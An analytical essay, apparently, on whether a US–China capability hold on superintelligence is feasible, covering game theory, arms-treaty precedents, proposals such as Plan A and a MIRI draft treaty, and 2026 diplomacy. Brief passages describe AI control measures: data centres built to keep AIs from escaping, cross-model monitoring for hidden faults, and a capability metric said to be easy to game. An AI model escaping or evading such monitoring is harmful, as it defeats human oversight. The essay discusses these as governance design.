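In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, better known as a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all help. Each could leave to chase a rabbit, but the stag is worth more, so a hunter leaves only if he expects someone else to leave first.

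The difference from a prisoner's dilemma is easiest to see in numbers. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one. This is a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the earlier calculation:

| | China holds | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets more by racing, and the same is true for China. If they play only once, both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

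The trust dilemma, with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, looks like this:

| | China holds | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here racing is better only if the other side races. If China holds, the United States gets 10 by holding and 2 by racing.

Katzke and Futerman derive these payoffs from an assumption made by people who want America to race, which is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival might attack the project before it was finished. An AI strong enough to defeat a superpower would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own government. A state that mainly wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

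They also explain how such a state could race anyway. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20% chance that China builds it if they do not. If they regard the two outcomes as equally bad, they build. On this account, inspections that cut the 20% to below 10% would change the decision without changing anyone's values.

Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the inspections do not have to be very good. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is the better choice once p is above one-ninth, or about 11%. This threshold depends on the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint. If that payoff were 3, each side would need to be at least 50% confident that the other would hold back.

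A trust dilemma also gives the best support for premise 2. Suppose one defector is enough to spoil the hold for everyone. A party in a group of eight then needs an 11% chance that all seven others will comply. If their decisions are independent, it must be about 73% confident in each of them, compared with 11% in the other party to a two-party deal. Companies under the same government do not decide independently, so the real difference between eight developers and two projects is smaller.

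Relative gains matter much less here too, as Snidal found for situations that are not prisoner's dilemmas to begin with. In the trust dilemma above, racing alone becomes more attractive than mutual restraint only if w is greater than 4, meaning that a government cares more than four times as much about a one-point gap as about a point for itself.

One objection is that leaders may prefer to win alone. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security, not dominance, but they quote Americans who sound more ambitious. Amodei, for instance, wrote in 2024 of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A leader who ranks sole victory above mutual restraint is in a prisoner's dilemma. If he prefers even an open race to mutual restraint, perhaps because he is sure of winning it, the game becomes Deadlock.

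Whether a leader faces a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends heavily on how likely he thinks it is that the winner would keep control. Suppose an American president values a controlled victory at 20, mutual restraint at 10 and a loss of control at 0. If he believes control is 90% likely, winning alone is worth 18 to him and he wants to race. At 40% it is worth 8, and he would rather hold back if China does. The two governments may also see the situation differently. If one is in a trust dilemma and knows the other is in a prisoner's dilemma, both will race in a single-round game.

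Katzke and Futerman treat being at a rival's mercy as just as bad as human extinction, but some leaders might think extinction is worse. If those leaders also want to win alone, and believe that an open race would probably end in extinction, they are playing Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Oye warns that playing Chicken repeatedly can make cooperation harder, because each driver wants a reputation for never swerving.

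Katzke and Futerman's analysis seems right only for leaders who believe that the danger of losing control is large. So a warning about alignment that convinced both governments would probably do more for a hold than reducing the number of parties would. There is some precedent for trying to change how a rival sees the game. According to Oye, American negotiators in the arms talks of 1969 to 1972 set out to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side would attack if neither could survive the retaliation.

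### What arms treaties suggest

Those talks, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), are the natural example of two powers reaching a deal. They began in November 1969 and took two and a half years. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement that froze their numbers of missile launchers for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles.

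The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had five parties and came out of a conference that lasted only twelve weeks. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to limit the total size of their battle fleets. The United States and Britain could keep 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

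If premise 2 were a strict law, the five governments should have taken longer than the two. They did not, partly because the American delegation opened with a detailed proposal naming the ships to scrap, including many American ones. Battleships were also ruinously expensive, and the five governments' shared wish to spend less on them made up for the larger number of parties.

Two-party deals seem to last longer, though not consistently. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States left in 2002, citing missile threats from countries outside the treaty. The naval treaty lasted until the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice that it would leave. Japanese naval officers had long resented a limit that fixed their fleet at three-fifths the size of the American one, so a complaint about relative gains arose even among five parties.

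The ABM Treaty even survived a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The United States could safely keep arguing because one radar did not give the Soviet Union a working defence, and a nationwide system would have taken years to build in plain view. In the repeated game, the United States would have detected cheating long before it could produce a permanent advantage.

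A hold on AI would have that advantage only if dangerous training runs were as hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman think they would be, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They acknowledge this could change if developers learned to spread a training run over many sites or get the same results from much less computing power.

The treaties also show why it matters what a deal limits. SALT I limited launchers, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. The Washington treaty limited battleships, so the navies competed to build large cruisers instead. A hold that capped only the computing power used in a training run would push developers towards better algorithms, which are much harder to detect by satellite than a radar or a battleship.

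## Whether governments can make the deal without merging their companies

Only governments sign treaties, and each then passes laws that make its companies comply. A deal on a capability hold between the United States and China would therefore have two signatories whether the countries together had two frontier developers or eight. In the earlier calculation, merging the companies removed only the risk that a company cheats while its government still wants to comply. A good law with competent inspectors might remove most of that risk with less upheaval.

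Governments joined the Chemical Weapons Convention without having to merge their chemical companies. Each member state must extend the treaty's bans to everyone on its territory through its own criminal law. International inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, since some ingredients of nerve gas also go into pesticides. The treaty came into force in 1997, but Congress did not pass the necessary law until 1998, and inspectors did not enter ordinary American chemical plants until 2000. Frontier AI could change greatly in three years, so a government that relied on such a law to bind its AI companies would need to pass it before signing a deal.

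### What a merger would add

The head of a national project could stop every large training run in an afternoon, while a regulator might have to send orders to four companies and defend each order in court. Congress could close much of this gap by requiring a licence for large runs. A company would then have to stop its run as soon as the regulator withdrew the licence, and any legal challenge would come afterwards. Merging the companies would also take a long time.

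Merging companies would not by itself reduce the number of sites to inspect, because inspectors visit data centres, not companies. If four companies that train their models in 20 data centres merged, inspectors would still have 20 data centres to visit. Anthropic and OpenAI also rent much of their computing power from other companies. A government that wanted fewer sites could order developers to move their largest training runs into a few licensed buildings without merging the developers.

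A merger might reduce lobbying, since several companies with shareholders would no longer be asking for a higher limit. But government laboratories lobby too. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, which design American nuclear weapons, met President Carter to argue against a complete ban on nuclear tests. The head of a national AI project would have similar access, and few outsiders would know enough to contradict them.

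A merger would help most with the domestic race. A common legal ceiling stops companies from racing past it, but they would still compete to be ready for when it rises, and each would have a reason to look for techniques that get around it. A merged project would have fewer separate teams looking for such techniques and less commercial reason to hide what they found.

### How Plan A works

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for a deal between two governments that leaves many companies in place. It is a recommendation written as a history of the years to 2040. In that history, American leaders make good decisions throughout, while other countries follow their own interests, including by trying to thwart America. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

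In the late 2020s, after a series of alarming models, the American government becomes convinced that it has lost control of events. It can't slow down only its own companies, because China would carry on and might gain a dangerous advantage. So the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. China agrees, partly because it has the same worries and partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie.

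Neither government trusts the other, so they start with the chips. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments order these companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. Officials then look for the chips already in use. Most are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips go to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can monitor how the other uses them. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.

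A government could still hide the other 1.5%. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with so few chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Training a single forbidden model would be much quicker. A training run that takes three months on 10% of the chips would take 20 months on 1.5%, or less if somebody found a more efficient method.

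For that reason the deal covers ideas as well as chips. *total research transparency would be nice* describes the main mechanism, in which the two countries open all their AI research to each other and the public. When a company discovers something worrying, regulators and rival researchers everywhere find out quickly and can argue about whether to ban it.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others keep training and selling models inside the monitored data centres. All are subject to one ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising it, at about the level of the greatest human geniuses, in a pause called a capability hold. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, in data centres built to keep them from escaping, until people trust AI enough to give it more authority in about 2040. Other countries follow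 the rules as observers with little say, in return for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth.

Alexander thinks the deal would probably not last much longer than a decade or two, so the countries should use that time. He points out that the United States and Russia let New START, their last treaty limiting nuclear weapons, expire in 2026.

In a discussion of the plan, one reader told the AI Futures Project that publishing all this research could spread a method for building superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader proposed restricting publication and stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know the method while outsiders did not, so each could use it in secret. Two secretive national projects that inspected each other would have the same problem.

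### Why its authors want several companies

One organisation would be easier to audit than several, but the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, worries about what the owner could do with it. Replying to a critic, a member of the team wrote that Plan A would give frontier AI to more companies in more countries and let the public see how they train it, which would make it harder for companies or governments to abuse their power. Axios' *First look* (2026) likewise lists spreading power among more companies and countries as one of the plan's main methods.

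In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Davidson and Hadshar came to a similar view. Their best guess is that merging would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power, though they are very uncertain.

Having several companies also helps with security. In Plan A, AIs from other companies and countries watch each AI at work and report anything suspicious to human monitors. An AI is probably better at monitoring a different model than a copy of itself, which may have the same hidden faults. A merged project could train different models to monitor each other, but it would have to do so deliberately and keep paying for them.

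Keeping the companies separate would offer little protection against the two governments acting together. One commenter predicted that any group powerful enough to carry out the plan would leave out the parts that protect everyone else, such as limits on what officials can read. This concern is stronger for a national project, where the government would also employ the people best placed to object.

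A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement doubted that a deal with China could coexist with private AI companies. If leaders believe that superintelligence is near and dangerous, the reader argued, they won't leave it in private hands, and if they don't, they have no reason to make a deal. But the US leaves most of its nuclear power stations in private hands, under licences that a federal regulator can suspend. The reader may still be right about the politics, since taking over the companies is much easier to explain to voters than a system of chip audits.

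### Who decides, and who gains

*AI 2040* describes in detail how the two countries would see what AI developers are doing, but gives much less detail on how they would settle a disagreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, discusses this using an episode that the scenario sets in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress towards AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators approve of this, but American regulators think it is dangerous because nobody could be sure that a model tested before release would stay safe afterwards. The dispute reaches the American president, who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and eventually agree to a ban.

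The critic argues that a treaty should replace this kind of bargaining with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to. Governments might refuse to sign without such rules, especially because the plan's last resort is a mutual threat to destroy computing power. The rules may be hard to add, because with only two parties nobody can break a tie, and neither country would want to give that power to others.

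The AI Futures Project replied that it would welcome a better procedure, and that muddling through with full information would still be an improvement on today's race. That answer is reasonable but incomplete. Two-party treaties have managed without a tie-breaker before. The ABM Treaty set up a commission where American and Soviet officials discussed suspected violations, but it could act only if both sides agreed.

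The ABM Treaty had an advantage over Plan A, however, because the old limits stayed in force if the two sides could not agree on a change. A fixed capability hold would work the same way. Plan A's ceiling rises, so the countries must keep agreeing on how far to raise it. A hold would still need decisions about new techniques, such as the Chinese company's, but fewer than Plan A needs.

Merging the companies would not help with this problem. If the discovery came from a Chinese national project, the president would still have to call Xi, and Xi would have more prestige at stake in the answer.

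The critic also doubted that China would want the deal. The scenario assumes that China fears losing to America, but the critic put the American lead in AI at about eight months and was not sure it would last or prove decisive. China leads in many other fields, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and its leaders may not believe that a few months in AI could outweigh those advantages. The author who replied conceded that this would weaken China's reason to sign. But he added that if China caught up, America would have more reason to want a deal, as the side falling behind usually does.

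His answer also shows that the plan's most generous assumption is that the leading country will give up its advantage. *AI 2040* justifies this by assuming that American leaders are wise. In *AI 2027*, the president refuses a pause because he is winning, which seems closer to how governments usually behave.

A ceiling on AI would not settle how much each country gains relative to the other. Alexander imagines that AI makes the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. The American economy would then multiply by 2.5 each year and the Chinese by 2, so the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese would grow about ninefold in ten years. In Plan A the two countries therefore also agree to confine AI-driven growth to special zones that both can monitor. They would be negotiating about much of their future economies, starting with AI.

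### A stricter draft

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the draft treaty that would make the United States and China the first members of a governing council. MIRI has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The treaty would require less bargaining than Plan A because it would stop more AI development. It would halt dangerous advances until development could continue safely, while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

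The draft limits the number of calculations used to train a model. Inspectors would track chips and check how they are being used, much as in Plan A. A limit on each training run works the same way for one developer or eight, so the number of companies mainly affects how many organisations the regulator has to watch.

The two proposals differ most over research. Plan A calls for researchers to publish it, while the MIRI draft would prohibit the dangerous part. A research ban is harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because an idea can be written down in a notebook. A merger could help a government supervise its scientists more closely by putting them all in one place. But under the MIRI draft, many of those scientists would have to stop the work that made them worth bringing together, and a single national project could preserve the team the government would need if it later decided to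 break the treaty.

### What the two governments did in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 but considered nothing as ambitious as either proposal. In Beijing in May they agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials defended the talks partly as a way to learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities.

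Officials from the two countries discussed AI again during trade negotiations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi came to Washington a few days later. Before they met, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi publicly urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs.

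They did agree to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ slightly. The White House said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November 2026". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese announcement called it AI.

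Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the American aims on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would share methods for testing models and warn each other of serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the arrangement does not commit either side to slowing AI development. A week later nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

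Chinese commentary on the November agenda was more specific. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposed that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do if a government fails to report one. These steps are modest, but a hold would need all of them. If the two countries can't agree on what a dangerous incident is, they will struggle to agree on what level of capability is dangerous.

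It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that on 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman gave no date and referred the question to other officials. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described the next session on 24 November as set for that month and mentioned no meeting. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said their talks would advance the dialogue, but no public report seems to describe a separate session between officials.

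After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi asked the two countries to address its security risks together.

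The meeting was friendly, but BigGo Finance reports that the United States had announced tighter restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips three days earlier. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who thought both governments might prefer to begin with something easier, such as farm trade, to build trust. It also reports that the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

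Abiri suggests that the next round discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Like the restriction on Fable 5, such rules would not cover training or internal use.

### What the companies offered

On 29 September, days after Xi's visit to Washington, Trump and American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

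The White House got six competing companies to accept common commitments without merging any of them. But these commitments are easy to accept compared with a hold. An auditor may find problems that embarrass a company, whereas a hold would require the company to stop improving its main product. The Accord is therefore weak evidence that the same companies would accept a hold, and because it is voluntary, it does not give the government the power to impose one.

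Some of the companies have gone further than the government asked. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The proposal resembles Plan A's moving ceiling, except that companies, not governments, would make the agreement.

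OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the N successive pieces of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model has a perplexity of 10 if it gives every correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten, and a perplexity of 4 if it gives each a probability of one in four, so lower perplexity means better prediction. A limit would forbid developers from lowering a model's perplexity below an agreed number until they had shown that the model was safe.

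Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he thought perplexity missed much of what makes a model capable and was easy to game. He also warned that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This can make a model much better at a task without improving its ability to predict text.

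Perplexity scores would be hard to compare in an international deal because models divide text into pieces in different ways. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 200. If the first has a perplexity of 16, the second has a perplexity of 4, because 16¹⁰⁰ equals 4²⁰⁰. Measuring per character would solve this, but American and Chinese negotiators would still have to agree on which texts and languages to use.

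Two national projects would need an agreed measure as much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. They might find it harder to develop one, because a government would probably classify its project's figures, whereas Kaplan could publish his company's within days of the proposal.

### Companies or governments

In 2026 the main obstacle was that neither government wanted a hold. Neither publicly proposed one, so the talks never got far enough for the number of companies to matter. Trump rejected much weaker rules than a hold would need. In September he said he was resisting new guardrails to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He would probably resist limits on a single national project for the same reason.

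China's position is harder to judge. Xi repeatedly called for human control of AI, but that doesn't rule out training ever more capable models, and Trump said in September that China also wanted to leave things as they were. Since the United States showed no interest in a hold, China could support safety in general terms without having to say whether it would accept one.

Advocates of consolidation can fairly reply that companies influence what governments want. AI companies employ lobbyists, and many investors would lose money if progress stopped. If these pressures explain most of Trump's resistance, taking the companies out of private hands might change American policy. But in late 2026 leaders of two of the three strongest developers were publicly discussing limits that the president had not asked for, so at least some of the companies were more willing to consider limits than the government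 was.

None of this proves that eight developers would obey a hold, because no government has ordered one. The case for merging them would be much stronger if both governments signed a deal and a company then blocked it in court or secretly trained a forbidden model. Even then, a government could first try prosecuting that company.

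## Third parties and divisions inside each country

A two-party deal could fail even if Washington and Beijing both meant to keep it. A developer in a country that never signed might exceed the ceiling, contrary to premise 4. Or one government might promise more than it could deliver, because its developers were still divided (premise 3) or did not obey it (premise 5).

### How far behind is far enough

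Suppose a French developer is two years behind when the United States and China stop at the ceiling. If it keeps moving at the frontier's old pace, it will reach the ceiling in two years. A one-year hold would be over by then, so the French developer couldn't undermine it. A five-year hold would give it three years to go past the ceiling while the two leading countries stood still. To prevent that, France would have to join the longer hold, or somebody would have to stop its developer by other means.

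How long the developer takes to catch up depends as much on its pace as on its starting point. If it moves at a fraction v of the frontier's old pace, it needs 2/v years.

| Pace during the hold | Years to reach the ceiling | Breaks a one-year hold? | Breaks a five-year hold? | Breaks a ten-year hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Half | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A quarter | 8 | No | No | Yes |

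To keep this developer below the ceiling, v must stay under 40% during a five-year hold and under 20% during a ten-year one. Its pace might fall anyway, because the leaders would no longer be producing better models for it to copy. But it could use AI at the permitted level to speed up its own research. At twice its old pace, it would catch up in one year, when the shortest of these holds ends.

### Open models and stolen ones

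The two-year figure assumes the outsider builds its own models. The outsider could instead start from somebody else's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model and train it further.

Chinese developers give away their model weights as a strategy. *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), a paper from the congressional commission on China, describes China as organised around open development and rapid deployment. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) cites a study in which Chinese open-weight models made up 17.1% of AI model downloads worldwide, compared with 15.9% for American ones.

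If a developer in either country published a model at the permitted ceiling during a hold, every outsider would catch up to that level the same day. The hold forbids only models above the ceiling, so the release would not break it, but outsiders would then need only chips and skill to go further. Anyone who stole such a model would gain the same advantage, possibly without anyone else knowing. So a hold of more than a year or two probably needs a ban on publishing the strongest permitted models and much better protection of their weights.

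China's present policy leans the other way. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) gives the thresholds for large models, taken from a social media account affiliated with state television:

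- more than 10²⁶ calculations in training
- more than 2 trillion parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights
- capability in the global top ten

These would be reasonable thresholds for deciding which models a hold covers. But the draft gives open-source technology automatic licences, and DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and received permission to publish. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says DeepSeek intends to keep its models open. Beijing has at least considered a real restriction. According to a July Reuters report cited by AsiaOne, officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (Zhipu) about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

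American restrictions may increase demand for open models. The Cairo Review argues that the Fable 5 dispute made Chinese open-weight models more attractive to foreign governments and companies because the US government can't withdraw them.

### The countries that make the chips

An outsider that already has a model at the ceiling still needs advanced chips to get past it, and a few countries control the supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory, and Japanese companies supply essential materials and equipment.

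None of these countries would be a signatory to a two-party deal, yet the best way to slow an outsider depends on them. The United States has some influence, having persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Persuading them to stop selling to France, or to their own developers, would be harder. Countries that chips only pass through matter too. Lin describes networks that smuggle restricted chips into China through Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and similar networks could supply a third party during a hold.

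Two rivals can sometimes persuade other countries to accept limits. In 1967, during the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither wanted more nuclear powers, and they offered other countries help with civilian nuclear energy in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. Nearly every state eventually joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea joined, then left and tested a bomb. Four exceptions in half a century is a good record for an arms treaty, but a capability hold could fail because of just one.

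### Two treaties that left China out

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. China had not signed the treaty and kept building missiles in this range. In 2017 the commander of American forces in the Pacific told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it.

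Russia also complained about its neighbours' missiles. In 2007 Russia and the United States jointly invited other countries to accept the same ban, without success. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned, and American officials later said that Russia had deployed it. Russia denied this and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania broke the treaty. When President Trump announced in 2018 that he would leave the treaty, he cited both Russia's violations and China's absence from it. The treaty ended in August 2019.

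Russian cheating looks like a more important cause of the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty than China's absence from it. The cheating gave the United States its legal grounds for leaving, and NATO allies who cared little about missiles in Asia endorsed the accusation. The United States had also tolerated the Chinese build-up for many years without withdrawing. China's absence mainly made the treaty less worth saving. If Russia had complied, the United States might have stayed some years longer, though American commanders in the Pacific would have liked the treaty less each year.

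New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. In 2020, the first Trump administration held out for a deal that included China, which delayed the treaty's extension. China refused, pointing out that its arsenal was far smaller. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and President Biden and Russia agreed to it in early 2021, days before the treaty would have expired.

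After that, the main damage to New START had other causes. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In February 2023 it suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year, but the two governments signed no agreement before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. By then China had about 600 warheads and was quickly adding more. American planners increasingly wanted enough weapons to deter Russia and China at once, which made a limit set with only Russia in mind less appealing.

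China's nuclear arsenal was still well below New START's limit when it began to weaken American support for the treaty. An AI developer in a third country might weaken support for a hold in the same way. If that developer came within a few months of the ceiling, both signatories might want to raise the ceiling before the developer reached it.

The comparison understates the risk from outsiders. China's missiles made the INF Treaty less useful, but the treaty still kept thousands of American and Soviet missiles out of Europe. A hold would fail completely if an outsider built the AI that everyone else had agreed not to build. There is also less time to deal with outsiders. About 20 years passed between the signing of the INF Treaty and the joint appeal to other countries, while the French developer in the example needs only two.

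### What each side could get approved at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), described international negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators bargain with each other, and each then has to win approval at home. Putnam called all the agreements a country would approve its "win-set". A deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap.

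Suppose both presidents would privately be happy with an 18-month hold, but Congress will accept no more than 12 months. China's security services refuse to admit American inspectors for a hold of less than nine months, because they think a shorter one isn't worth the intrusion. The two sides can then agree on nine to 12 months. If a new Congress lowers its maximum to six, no deal is possible, even though neither president has changed his mind.

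A narrow win-set also helps in bargaining. An American negotiator who can truthfully say the Senate would reject an offer may get a better one. Each side therefore has a reason to exaggerate the opposition it faces at home, and if both do, they may miss a deal that both countries would have approved.

Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, when a government chooses to break an agreement, from involuntary defection, when it can't get the agreement approved or carried out. In 1996 President Clinton signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it three years later by 51 votes to 48. Treaties need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president might prefer an executive agreement, which avoids that vote but is easier for the next president to drop. AI policy already changed this way when Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety soon after taking office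 (Camp and Bachman, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*).

Merging the American companies would not change the vote count in the Senate. It might narrow the win-set, the range of deals that could win approval at home, if the Defense Department ran the national project, because the military would object to Chinese inspectors more strongly than a cloud company would. China has no comparable vote, but Putnam's idea of approval includes the consent of anyone whose cooperation an agreement needs, such as a ministry that controls access to a data centre.

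Foreign pressure can also help one side of an argument at home. Putnam's main example was the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. In each government, a strong minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and the summit helped that minority win. American officials who favoured limits on AI could use a Chinese promise in the same way.

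### Who has authority and who has expertise

Even after the deal is approved, each government needs people who can carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of the two governments, finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both. The agencies that know how to test advanced models are usually different from the ones that can give orders about them. Asia Society divides the work into five functions, which are distributed roughly as follows.

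| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Energy Department | Research institutes such as Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Security | National Security Agency, other cyber agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security, the military |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | National Development and Reform Commission, industry ministry |
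| Diplomacy | Treasury, State Department | Foreign and commerce ministries |
| Political decisions | The president | Xi Jinping and other party leaders |

CAISI knows more about testing than any other part of the American government, but its agreements with companies are voluntary and it can't block a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting since 2024. The Treasury leads the talks with China because they grew out of trade negotiations, but it has only a small staff for them.

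In China, the Cyberspace Administration has the clearest power over individual models, since companies must register public AI services with it. But it specialises in online content, and no Chinese agency has both the skill and the authority to judge frontier AI's risks. The foreign ministry can negotiate but ranks too low to direct the security services or economic planners. Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design", because Xi has split responsibility for AI among senior leaders. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, oversees the Cyberspace Administration, while Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology policy.

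Asia Society blames this gap for the failure of the first official AI dialogue, held in Geneva in 2024. Generalist diplomats ran it, and it did not continue under the next American president. That explanation seems only partly right. The new administration reversed much of its predecessor's AI policy, so it might have dropped a dialogue run by engineers too. Asia Society's stronger point is that the two governments will probably need at least one to two years to build working channels. If they began building only after agreeing to a one-year hold, the hold could end before they were ready to monitor it.

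Consolidation would help premise 5 most here. The head of a national project would have both the experts and the power to give orders, but would also be judging their own work. The American Atomic Energy Commission had this problem because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split it up in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate body. A national AI project would need an independent inspector from the start, which would restore some of the division that merging was supposed to remove.

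### Whether China has merged its developers

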